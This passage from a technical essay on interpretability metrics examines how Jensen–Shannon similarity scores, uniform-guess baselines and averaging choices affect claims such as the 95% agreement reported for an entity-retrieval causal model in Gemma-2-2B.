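The same calculation for $q$ gives 0.041. The average is 0.047, so the JSS is 0.953, even though the explanation gives the second token three times the probability that the language model does. On this one prediction, top-token agreement is 100% and one minus the total variation is 80%, and a paper could report either of these or the JSS as "agreement".

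An explanation can get the top token wrong and still have a high JSS. If the network gives two tokens 63% and 37% and the explanation predicts 37% and 63%, the JSS is 0.951. The total variation between these distributions is 0.26, which is about the highest possible at a JSS of 0.95, because *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) proves that mirrored pairs like this one have the lowest possible Jensen–Shannon divergence for a given total variation.

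The JSS also sets a lower limit on the total variation. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) gives a bound, due to Lin, by which the divergence in base 2 is never more than the total variation. With a JSS of 0.95, the total variation is therefore at least 0.05. It is exactly 0.05 if, for example, the two models agree on 95% of the probability and each puts its remaining 5% on a token that the other excludes. The "95%" is literally the share of probability in the right place only when the total variation is exactly 0.05.

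Scores are generally high because the divergence grows roughly with the square of small differences. Halving every error cuts the divergence to about a quarter, so the scores of moderately good explanations cluster near 1. The square root of the divergence, which mathematicians use as a distance, grows roughly in proportion to small differences. For the prediction of (0.7, 0.3), the square root is 0.22, and subtracting it from one gives a score of 0.78 instead of 0.95.

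### Restricting the comparison to candidate answers

A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but a causal model usually predicts only a few possible answers. Researchers therefore often apply the softmax to the logits of those answers alone, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do with the 20 possible answers in their retrieval task. The answers' probabilities then add up to 100%, even if the language model gave them little probability over its full vocabulary.

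In the earlier example, the network gives "Mary" 49%, "John" 1.4%, and all other tokens together 49.6%. If we restrict the comparison to the two names, "Mary" has 97.2% and "John" 2.8%, and an explanation that predicts these numbers gets a perfect JSS. If we keep the other tokens, its JSS is 0.69, because it gives them no probability while the network gives them about half.

Comparing all tokens is more important under interventions because they can disrupt the network. Suppose an intervention pushes 99% of the probability onto "the" and leaves the remaining 1% divided between the names in the same proportion. The score restricted to the names is still perfect, while the JSS over all tokens is 0.04.

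A decomposition in the proof from *Learning to Infer* shows what goes missing. Let $J$ be the set of candidates, let $a$ and $b$ be the total probabilities that the network and the explanation give them, and let $p_J$ and $q_J$ be the two distributions after restriction. Then

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = a\,D(p_J\,\|\,q_J) + a\log\frac{a}{b} + \sum_{t\notin J} p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

A restricted score keeps only $D(p_J\,\|\,q_J)$. It drops the second term, which compares the total probability on candidates, and the third, which covers all other tokens. It also drops the weight $a$, so a run in which the network puts little probability on the candidates counts as much as one in which it puts all its probability on them.

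There are still good reasons to compare only the relevant tokens. A hypothesis about how the network chooses between two names doesn't cover how often it outputs "the" or "her" instead, and a full comparison would penalize the hypothesis for that. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly point out that KL divergence over the whole output also captures variation that researchers may not care about. However, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, finds it valuable to score answers relative to the rest of the vocabulary, because this shows whether the network would actually output the answer and whether an intervention changed the answers specifically or shifted all tokens together.

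A simple compromise is to add an "any other token" option to both distributions. The causal model then has to predict how much probability falls outside the candidates, but not how the network divides it among the other tokens. Alternatively, researchers can keep the restricted score and report the average of $a$ next to it.

### The score of an uninformed guess

JSS is 0 only when the two distributions don't overlap, so an explanation that gives every candidate some probability always scores above 0. A natural baseline for judging a score is therefore the score of a uniform guess, which uses no information.

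Suppose there are 20 candidates and the network is certain of one. A uniform guess gives each candidate 5%, so the midpoint gives the right answer 52.5% and each of the others 2.5%. The two halves of the divergence are

$$D(p\,\|\,m) = \log_2\frac{1}{0.525} \approx 0.930$$

$$D(q\,\|\,m) = 0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.525} + 0.95\log_2 2 \approx 0.780$$

They average 0.855, so the JSS is 0.145. The same guess scores much higher if the network is less certain. This table shows the guess's score when the network divides its probability evenly among some of the 20 candidates.

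| Candidates that share the network's probability | JSS of a uniform guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1 |

When the target is diffuse, the uniform guess can even score higher than a partly correct hypothesis. If the network divides its probability among five candidates, an explanation that puts all its probability on one of them scores 0.39, while the uniform guess scores 0.45. Anything that spreads out the target raises the uniform guess's score, including averaging the network's distributions over many runs before comparing them.

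The same JSS can therefore represent different amounts of improvement over a uniform guess. When the network is certain of one of the 20 candidates, a score of 0.95 covers 94% of the distance between a uniform guess and a perfect prediction. When the network spreads its probability evenly over ten of them, the same score covers only 84%. In the entity-retrieval experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a uniform guess scores about 0.5 on average, so improvements over guessing fall mostly in the upper half of the scale.

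## A worked case: the entity-retrieval model with 95% agreement

The abstract of *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al., ICLR 2026) reports a causal model that predicts next-token distributions "with 95% agreement". This figure is an average JSS of 0.95 for one small network on one task. On the same data, a uniform guess averages 0.50, and the explanation most earlier researchers favored averages 0.44.

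That earlier explanation is the positional hypothesis from the first section. Prakash and colleagues, for example, propose that the network gives each character, object and state an "ordering ID" that marks its order of appearance, and uses these IDs to look up answers. The best evidence for such accounts came from texts with two or three groups. In *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, the slides for their conference talk, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger show that the network relies less and less on position as the number of groups grows, yet its accuracy stays above 98%. It must therefore have another way to find the answer.

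### Three mechanisms

The test texts contain up to 20 groups of two or three entities each. In the music task, a group consists of a person, a genre and an instrument, as in "Mary performed pop music on the guitar". The question names two of the three and asks for the other, the target. The target can be the first, second or third entity in its group.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues write three hypotheses as causal models, each with one intermediate variable:

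- Positional: $P$ := the position of the group that the question is about; output := the target in group $P$.
- Lexical: $L$ := the entity named in the question; output := the target in the group that contains $L$.
- Reflexive: $R$ := a pointer to the answer entity itself; output := that entity, provided it occurs in the text.

The lexical mechanism is the most intuitive of these. To answer "What does Tim love?", the network finds the group that contains Tim and outputs the food in that group.

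The reason for the reflexive mechanism is that attention never moves information from later tokens to earlier ones. When the network reads "Tim loves tea", it cannot record at "Tim" that Tim goes with tea. If the question is "Who loves tea?", a search for an entity marked "goes with tea" will therefore not find him. But the network can store a pointer to Tim at the later token "tea". It then retrieves this pointer at "tea" in the question, and later layers follow it back to "Tim".

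All three mechanisms give the same answer on ordinary inputs, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of inputs for which an interchange intervention makes the predictions differ. This is their example with four groups:

| Input | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim | tea |
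| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann | pie |

The researchers copy the last-token vector from the counterfactual run into the original run. In the counterfactual input, Ann is in group 2. If the vector holds a position, the network should output jam, the food in group 2 of the original. If it holds the name Ann, the network should output ale, what Ann loves in the original. If it holds a pointer to "pie", the network should output pie. If the vector has no effect on retrieval, the output should still be tea.

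Copying this one vector sets all three variables at once, and their effects are distinguishable only because the counterfactual input makes each one select a different group.

### What the interventions showed

In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, the last-token vector carries the information for retrieval at layers 16 to 18. Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced this vector with a copied one at the last layer before it starts to carry the answer. With 20 groups, position alone determined the output when the copied vector pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, the network output the positional answer only about 20% of the time.

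Many of the other outputs came from groups near the one the positional mechanism selects, so the positional signal in the middle of the list is blurred but still present. The rest mostly followed the reflexive or lexical mechanism. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the target came first in its group, as the argument about attention suggests, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when the target came last.

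*Bucketing the Good Apples* repeats the positional test on the same network with ten groups and finds the same U-shaped curve. An automatic procedure sorted inputs by whether the positional hypothesis holds for them, and it separated questions about groups 1, 2, 3 and 10 from those about groups 4 to 9.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs can stay above 98% even as the positional signal blurs and becomes unreliable, because the mechanisms support each other. When interventions made position agree with either the reflexive or the lexical mechanism, the network consistently chose the entity on which they agreed.

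### The fitted causal model

To predict whole distributions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three hypotheses in one causal model. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups of the original text that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select, which are 2, 1 and 3 in the example above. The model gives the candidate answer in group $i$ the logit

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_R]$$

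The first term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on group $i_P$. The other two are spikes, each of which raises the logit of a single group. The width of the Gaussian varies with its place in the list of $n$ groups:

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\Big(\frac{i_P}{n}\Big)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

With 20 groups, the simplified model has 44 parameters: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and the three coefficients of $\sigma$. The researchers fitted them separately for each position of the target.

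The area under a Gaussian is fixed, so a wider one has a lower peak. A single positional weight can therefore dominate at the edges of the list and be outweighed in the middle. Suppose, with made-up values, that $w_{\text{pos}} = 20$, the lexical spike is 4 on group 18, and there is no reflexive term. If position points to group 1 and $\sigma$ is 1, the Gaussian peaks at a logit of 8, and the positional answer gets 94% of the probability and the lexical one 2%. If position points to group 10 and $\sigma$ is 4, the peak is only 2. The positional answer then gets 5% and the lexical one 52%, with most of the rest on the groups around group 10. In the fitted model, the Gaussian is narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

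The formula adds the three terms and omits interactions between the signals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed that, in the network, the lexical signal gets stronger and the positional one weaker when the two point to nearby groups, and that a nearby reflexive signal suppresses the lexical one.

### Data and fitting

Each index ranges from 1 to 20, which gives 8,000 combinations. For each combination, the researchers ran 150 interchange interventions with different entities, making 1.2 million interventions in total. They applied a softmax to the logits of the 20 candidate answers and averaged the 150 resulting distributions. The causal model therefore has to predict the average distribution for each combination, not the outcomes of single runs.

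They used 70% of the combinations (5,600) for fitting and 15% each for validation and testing. The loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so fitting directly maximized the score they report. With only 44 parameters and 5,600 distributions of 20 probabilities each, overfitting is not a serious worry.

Any particular value of $i_L$, such as 7, occurs in about 280 training combinations. The held-out combinations test whether the weight learned from those also works with new pairs of $i_P$ and $i_R$. A good test score therefore supports the additive form of the model, but it doesn't show that the same weights would work for another task or another way of phrasing the groups.

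### The scores

The main results are for Gemma-2-2B on the music task. Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored the full model, versions without some of its terms, and two versions with a different positional term. The "oracle" version replaces the Gaussian in that term with the network's average logits for each positional index. The "one-hot" version replaces the Gaussian with a spike on the group that position selects.

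| JSS by place of the target | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Full model, oracle position | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Full model, one-hot position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
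| Lexical term only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive term only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Earlier view (all probability on the positional answer) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The earlier view does worse than a uniform guess in every column, but the previous section showed that this can happen even when a hypothesis is partly correct. Its average JSS of 0.44 is the score it would get if the network gave the positional answer a probability of about 24%, nearly five times the 5% that a uniform guess assigns to it.

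A positional explanation scores far higher when it assigns some probability to the other 19 candidates. With the target in second place, replacing the positional spike with a Gaussian raises the score from 0.46 to 0.84, and adding the lexical and reflexive mechanisms then raises it to 0.96. If we add those two mechanisms first and keep the spike, the score rises from 0.46 to 0.85, and switching to the Gaussian then raises it to 0.96. The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 therefore does not measure what the lexical and reflexive mechanisms contribute.

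The better evidence for them comes from removing one term at a time. When the target comes first, agreement drops to 0.69 without the reflexive term but is still 0.94 without the lexical one. When the target comes third, the pattern reverses, with agreement at 0.92 without the reflexive term and 0.75 without the lexical one. We would expect this if the direction of attention determines which mechanism is available.

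How much the lexical term matters for targets in first place depends on the measure. Removing it lowers the JSS by only 0.01, but raises the KL divergence from 0.22 to 0.39 with the network's distribution first. In the other order, the divergence falls slightly, from 0.31 to 0.30. The network apparently gives some probability to lexical answers that get very little from the reduced model, and this difference barely affects the JSS.

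The single-spike rows need more caution. In the first column, the lexical term alone scores 0.12, while the uniform guess scores 0.44. A model with an adjustable spike could match the uniform guess by setting the spike's weight to zero, so these rows probably show predictions that put all the probability on one answer, as in the earlier view. If so, fitting the weight would raise the scores, and the rows understate how well each mechanism can predict alone.

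### A floor and a ceiling

The uniform guess and the oracle give us a scale on which to read the other scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report both but don't rescale their results. We can do it by setting the uniform guess to 0% and the oracle to 100%:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{JSS} - \text{JSS}_{\text{uniform}}}{\text{JSS}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{uniform}}}$$

Since the published scores have two decimals, the results below are accurate to within a few percentage points.

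| Rescaled score by place of the target | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 98% | 95% | 96% |
| Full model, one-hot position | 81% | 68% | 77% |
| Without positional term | 44% | 27% | 38% |
| Without lexical term | 96% | 83% | 55% |
| Without reflexive term | 48% | 73% | 91% |
| Positional term only | 48% | 66% | 53% |
| Earlier view | −4% | −27% | −9% |

The full model still does very well, so its result does not depend on a lenient scale, but the weaker explanations look much worse than before. The Gaussian alone has a JSS of 0.84 for targets in second place, which is only two thirds of the distance from the uniform guess to the oracle. Without the positional term, the three scores of 0.67 or 0.68 become 44%, 27% and 38% of that distance. These percentages differ because the uniform guess scores highest for targets in second place, where the network spreads its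 probability most widely.

A uniform guess is a reasonable baseline here because the design points each mechanism to every group equally often, which leaves little reason to favor one group without knowing the intervention. In other experiments, the network may produce some answers more often than others overall, and a constant guess that reflects this imbalance would be a stricter baseline.

The oracle's score is an upper limit only for models that change the shape of the positional term. The oracle adds the same two spikes to the positional logits as the full model, so it also leaves out interactions between the mechanisms. These interactions, together with random variation in the 150 runs per combination, may explain why it scores only 0.96 to 0.98. A causal model that included the interactions could score above 100% on this scale. The full model scores 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the oracle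 because it assumes a Gaussian shape for the positional term.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) shows why such baselines matter. The researchers used the same method to explain how language models choose between "he", "she" and "they" for a person mentioned earlier. Their mixture combines the pronoun the text gave the person, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotypical pronoun for the person's occupation. It scores between 0.915 and 0.995 across ten models, which they take to mean that the three mechanisms account for almost all of the behavior.

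The table doesn't include a uniform guess, but we can calculate its minimum score. Even if the network is certain of its answer, a uniform guess has a JSS of at least 0.54 with three candidates, compared with 0.145 with 20. Much simpler explanations also do nearly as well as the full mixture. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, every version with only one mechanism left scores at least 0.980, compared with 0.991 for all three. For the 13-billion-parameter model, removing the first mechanism raises the score from 0.953 to 0.975. The full mixture could have matched this by setting one weight to zero, so its lower score must come from the fitting or from differences between the data used to fit and to test it. The high scores in these cases provide little evidence that the network uses all three mechanisms.

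### Testing the reflexive pointer

In the four-group example, the reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", which is also the answer to the counterfactual question. The network might output "pie" because the copied vector contains a pointer to that word, or because it already contains the answer. The formula's reflexive term is a spike on the same group in either case, so the JSS would be identical.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with counterfactual inputs whose answer doesn't occur in the original text. In their example, Ann loves cod in the counterfactual, but the original never mentions cod. If the copied vector contained the answer itself, the network should output cod, whereas a pointer to cod would have no target in the original text. When they copied the vector at the usual layer, Gemma-2-2B did not output cod. Without a usable pointer, it relied on the blurred positional signal.

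The network might also have had the answer but suppressed it because the word was missing from the text. To check this, the researchers copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval. The network then output words like "cod", which rules out suppression.

They also blocked attention from the last token to the answer entity in the original text. With the vector from the usual layer, the network could no longer produce the reflexive answer. With the vector from the next layer, blocking made no difference because the vector already contained the answer.

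A further experiment traced where the pointer comes from. For targets in first place, the researchers blocked attention from the queried word in the question to its earlier occurrence in the text and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. For targets in second place, where the network can also use the lexical mechanism, they blocked attention from the queried word to the correct answer at every layer, and accuracy was still 86%. The reflexive mechanism therefore has to collect something from the text before the last token can use it, while the lexical mechanism mostly doesn't need this step. These experiments are better evidence for a pointer than the JSS of 0.95, because a pointer and a copied answer predict different results in them.

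### Which results have a similarity score

*Mixing Mechanisms* covers ten tasks and nine networks with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but gives a JSS for only four combinations of network and task. In the other experiments, the researchers counted how often the network's answer matched each mechanism and compared the patterns.

| Experiment | Networks and tasks | Result measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted causal model | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B; music and sports | JSS and KL divergence |
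| Other networks | nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models; music and boxes | answers per mechanism |
| Other tasks | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B; all ten tasks | answers per mechanism |
| 3 to 20 groups | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B; music and boxes | answers per mechanism |
| Varied phrasing | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B; music and boxes | answers per mechanism |
| Filler text | Gemma-2-2B; boxes | answers per mechanism |

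In the four scored combinations, the full model gets between 0.92 and 0.96 at every target position. On the rescaled measure, Gemma-2-2B reaches 93% to 98% and Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, reaches 85% to 93%. The oracle scores 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen, so a Gaussian describes its positional signal less well. The earlier view scores higher on Qwen, at 0.51 to 0.57, about the same as a uniform guess. The claim that it is worse than guessing therefore holds clearly only for Gemma.

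By these counts, position dominates at the beginning and end of the list in all nine networks and the other mechanisms take over in the middle, although in the Qwen family position becomes more effective as the models get larger. The researchers also padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group text and found much the same pattern, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same kind of count to compare networks with different ways of encoding token positions. We can see from such counts which mechanisms a network uses, but not whether the formula would predict the probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter network as well as it does in a small one.

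The same limit applies to the filler-text experiment, on which the abstract bases its claim that the causal model generalizes to much longer inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 sentences that mention no entities to track, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted up to 500 tokens of them between neighboring groups. The pattern remained stable up to about ten times the original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, while positional answers and answers from neighboring groups became slightly more common. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

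The researchers suggest that this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. It also means the weights fitted on short texts would probably need refitting for the longest ones. The experiment shows that the same mechanisms remain active, but it does not show that the original model still has a JSS of 0.95.

Later work supports parts of this account. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) finds that the internal "addresses" networks use to locate facts are closer together in the middle of a list, which would explain why the positional signal is blurred there. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar spread to neighboring positions when the text removes an object from a box, but little or none when the prompt contains two worked examples.

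*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) finds that position helps predict which questions seven language models get wrong. But in its task, the language models do best on early items rather than at both ends of the list, and their wrong answers come from neighboring positions no more often than chance. A Gaussian centered on the correct position would predict that neighbors are chosen more often than chance, so at least this part of the formula may not carry over to other retrieval tasks.

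## What the average over a dataset hides

Suppose a network is certain of answer A on half of its inputs and certain of answer B on the other half. An explanation predicts 50% for each answer on every input. If we average the network's distributions before comparing them with the explanation's predictions, we get (0.5, 0.5), and the explanation has a perfect JSS of 1.

We could also score each input first and then average the scores. On an input where the network answers A, we compare (1, 0) with (0.5, 0.5). The midpoint is (0.75, 0.25), and

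$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{0.75} + \frac{1}{2}\Big(0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.75} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25}\Big) \approx 0.31$$

The inputs with answer B give the same value, so the average JSS is 0.69. Both calculations use the same network, explanation and runs, and differ only in the order of averaging.

### Why averaging first never lowers the score

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that one token gives us about whether the network or the explanation produced it, if a coin toss chose between them. Averaging the predicted distributions over inputs first leaves us with only the token, while scoring each input separately also tells us which input the token belongs to. Extra knowledge can't reduce the information we get on average, so the average of the separate scores is at least as large as the divergence between the averaged distributions.

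The formal proof starts from the fact that $x \log x$ is a convex function. For positive numbers $a_k$ and $b_k$ with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, convexity implies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k a_k\log\frac{a_k}{b_k} \ \geq\ \bar a\log\frac{\bar a}{\bar b}$$

Let $a_k$ be the probability that the network gives a token on input $k$, and $b_k$ the probability that the explanation gives it. Adding up the inequality over all tokens yields

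$$D(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q) \leq \frac{1}{n}\sum_k D(p_k\,\|\,q_k)$$

This property is called joint convexity, and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves it for a whole family of divergences that includes KL. To extend it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, note that the midpoint of $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ is the average of the midpoints $m_k$. We can therefore apply the inequality once to the pairs $(p_k, m_k)$ and once to the pairs $(q_k, m_k)$. Taking half of each result gives

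$$\text{JSD}(\bar p, \bar q) \leq \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \text{JSD}(p_k, q_k)$$

Since JSS is one minus the divergence, averaging the distributions before comparing them never lowers it. If the explanation makes the same prediction for every input and gives every token nonzero probability, the two scores are equal only when the network's distribution is also the same on every input.

### How much averaging first adds

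For KL divergence, we can calculate the difference exactly. Suppose the explanation predicts the same distribution $q$ for all the inputs we average. For each input and token, we can split the log ratio into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_k(t)}{q(t)} = \log\frac{p_k(t)}{\bar p(t)} + \log\frac{\bar p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Averaging over the tokens and then over the inputs gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k D(p_k\,\|\,q) = D(\bar p\,\|\,q) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k D(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)$$

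*Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) calls this the compensation identity. The left side is the mean divergence of the inputs. The right side is the divergence of their mean plus their spread around that mean. In the example with answers A and B, the mean divergence is 1 bit, the divergence of the mean is 0, and the spread is 1 bit.

The spread doesn't depend on $q$, so researchers can calculate it from the network's runs alone and report it next to the averaged score. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) shows that the spread equals the entropy (uncertainty) of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions, so it is large when the network assigns high probability to different tokens on different inputs.

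The spread is the same for every such $q$, so averaging first lowers the KL divergence of all these explanations by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. JSS doesn't have this property. Suppose the network assigns probability 1 to A on 70% of inputs and to B on the other 30%.

| Prediction for every input | JSS, averaging first | JSS, scoring each input first |
|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 1.00 | 0.734 |
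| 80% A, 20% B | 0.99 | 0.741 |

If we score each input first, the JSS slightly favors the explanation that gets the overall frequencies wrong.

### When to average first

Averaging first is legitimate when the claim is about the typical response. For example, a researcher might claim that an intervention makes the network favor the first few items in a list, whatever words the list contains. The choice of words then adds variation that the claim doesn't address, and averaging over many word choices removes it.

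Averaging before scoring is misleading when the claim is about each input. In this example, the network puts all its probability on one answer for every input, but the explanation predicts 50% for A and 50% for B. The explanation gets a perfect score, yet it doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do on the next input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged 150 runs before scoring, so we can't tell from their JSS whether the network mixes its mechanisms within each run or switches between them from run to run.

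Formal work on causal abstraction includes both averaging before comparing and averaging after. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) defines one distance as an average of distances over interventions, but its climate example compares the averages of two distributions.

### Good averages with bad cases

Even if we score each input first, a single average hides how the scores vary. A mean JSS of 0.95 could come from a score of 0.95 on every input, or from a perfect score on 95% of inputs and a score of 0 on the other 5%, where the explanation is completely wrong.

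In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits for this variation, including the one for the indirect object task. They paired each of 1,000 sentences with each of 1,000 "corrupted" sentences that follow the same pattern but contain other names, objects and places. For each of the million pairs, they ran the circuit on the first sentence and replaced the contributions of everything outside the circuit with values from the corrupted sentence. They then measured the KL divergence of the result from the full network's next-token distribution.

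| KL divergence | Indirect object | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 5.15 | 2.09 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 4.23 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 5.31 |

The circuit in the last column completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. Its worst cases are pairs in which the original and corrupted years allow very different completions. For example, if the original year ends in 94, only a few completions are valid, but if the corrupted year ends in 01, nearly all are. Even in the ten worst pairs, the circuit and the network had the same top token.

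The indirect object circuit matches the network poorly even on average. Its average divergence is 5.15, which means that the tokens the network outputs are typically at least 35 times as probable under the network as under the circuit. Many of its worst cases involve romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in such contexts. The dataset contains only eight different objects, so the circuit could do even worse on others.

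Researchers who care about rare failures can report a high percentile or the maximum instead of the mean. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) notes that earlier methods for learning abstractions use either the average over interventions or the worst case. The maximum depends heavily on which inputs were sampled, so a percentile is easier to estimate, but it doesn't show what the badly explained inputs have in common.

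### Sorting inputs by whether the explanation works

*Bucketing the Good Apples* gives a method for finding the inputs on which a causal model works. The method starts with pairs of inputs. A pair is "interchange-consistent" if the causal model correctly predicts the network's output both when we copy the internal value from the first input to the second and when we copy it from the second to the first. If the causal model has several variables, this must hold for each of them.

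The method has four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the explanation.
2. Find an alignment map, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS).
3. Test all pairs of inputs, and draw a graph in which a line connects each interchange-consistent pair. Then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Each group is a "bucket", and the inputs left over form a bucket of their own.
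4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of new inputs.

Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long, so the search in step 3 starts from each of the ten inputs with the most connections. It keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely connected, and stops when the density would fall below 98%. Testing all pairs is also slow, since 512 inputs require 261,632 interventions.

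The first experiment used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to judge whether the formula "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$" is true of six tokens. Each part is a simple comparison, such as whether two tokens are equal. DAS found a place in the network where the variable for the final answer had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. The buckets show why it was not higher. "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is always false in one bucket and always true in the other.

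We would expect this if that part of the network holds only $o_3$. When "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false for both inputs, the answer is $o_3$, so copying $o_3$ works as well as copying the answer. When it is true for both, the answer is "true" regardless of what we copy. The intervention can fail only if the inputs come from different buckets. If each part is true half of the time, independently of the others, copying $o_3$ alone would give an IIA of 81%, close to the DAS result.

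The split suggested adding "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the causal model as a separate variable. When the researchers repeated the procedure for this variable, the new buckets separated inputs by $o_1$. They had recovered the structure of the formula starting from only the final answer.

The second experiment, described earlier, tested the positional hypothesis on Gemma-2-2B, and its buckets separated the edges of the list from the middle. Only 24% of all pairs of inputs were interchange-consistent. The researchers then trained two classifiers to select new inputs where the hypothesis should work. One used only the position of the queried group, and the inputs it selected had an IIA of 90%. The other used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates an activation vector into a long list of mostly inactive features, and the inputs it selected had an IIA of 98%. The network's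 activations therefore contain more information about when the hypothesis works than position alone. A classifier can also raise the IIA by selecting fewer inputs, so the size of a bucket matters as much as its IIA.

The third experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities. The aim was to find a subspace that holds a city's language but not its country, continent or other attributes. Copying this subspace from Paris to San Francisco should make the network output French as the language of San Francisco. The subspace found by a variant of DAS had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out pairs. The method then sorted the cities into an English-speaking bucket and a Spanish-speaking bucket, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a large remainder with a very low IIA.

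The two high scores are weaker evidence than they look. Copying the language of one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention with no effect would score 100% within the bucket. The researchers conclude that the subspace fails to represent language in general. The positional buckets are better evidence because they contain questions about different groups. Copying a position from the first group to the last should change the answer, so an intervention with no effect would fail.

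Sorting inputs after seeing the results makes it easy to find a subset on which any given explanation looks good. The classifier provides some protection because it has to identify the subset again among new inputs. The researchers also note that they tested mostly simple hypotheses with one variable, and that large buckets may be harder to find when several variables interact.

### How precise is a score?

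All these scores are estimates from samples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that researchers who look for circuits seldom report how uncertain their results are. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee proposes to begin by stating exactly what the score is supposed to estimate:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D},\ I\sim\Pi}\big[Y(X, I)\big]$$

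Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which we draw inputs, $\Pi$ is the intervention distribution, and $Y$ is the score of a single test, between 0 and 1. The quantity $\theta$, called the estimand, is the average we would get from infinitely many tests. A paper reports the average $\hat\theta_n$ of $n$ tests. If the tests are independent and we fix their number in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

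$$|\hat\theta_n - \theta| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose we want to know a score to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. We set $\delta = 0.05$ and need

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.02^2} \approx 4{,}612$$

We need four times as many tests to halve the margin to 1 point. With 512 test pairs, as in the experiments on months and weekdays in Llama, the margin is 6 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it allows for scores that vary as much as possible. For an IIA of 85% on 512 independent pairs, a standard binomial interval has a margin of about 3 points.

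The number of independent tests can be much smaller than the number of interventions. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use a million pairs but reuse each sentence 1,000 times, so they conservatively count the pairs as 1,000 independent samples. They also calculate how many samples they need to bound a percentile. With 1,049 independent samples, they can be 95% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile.

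### Checking results along the way

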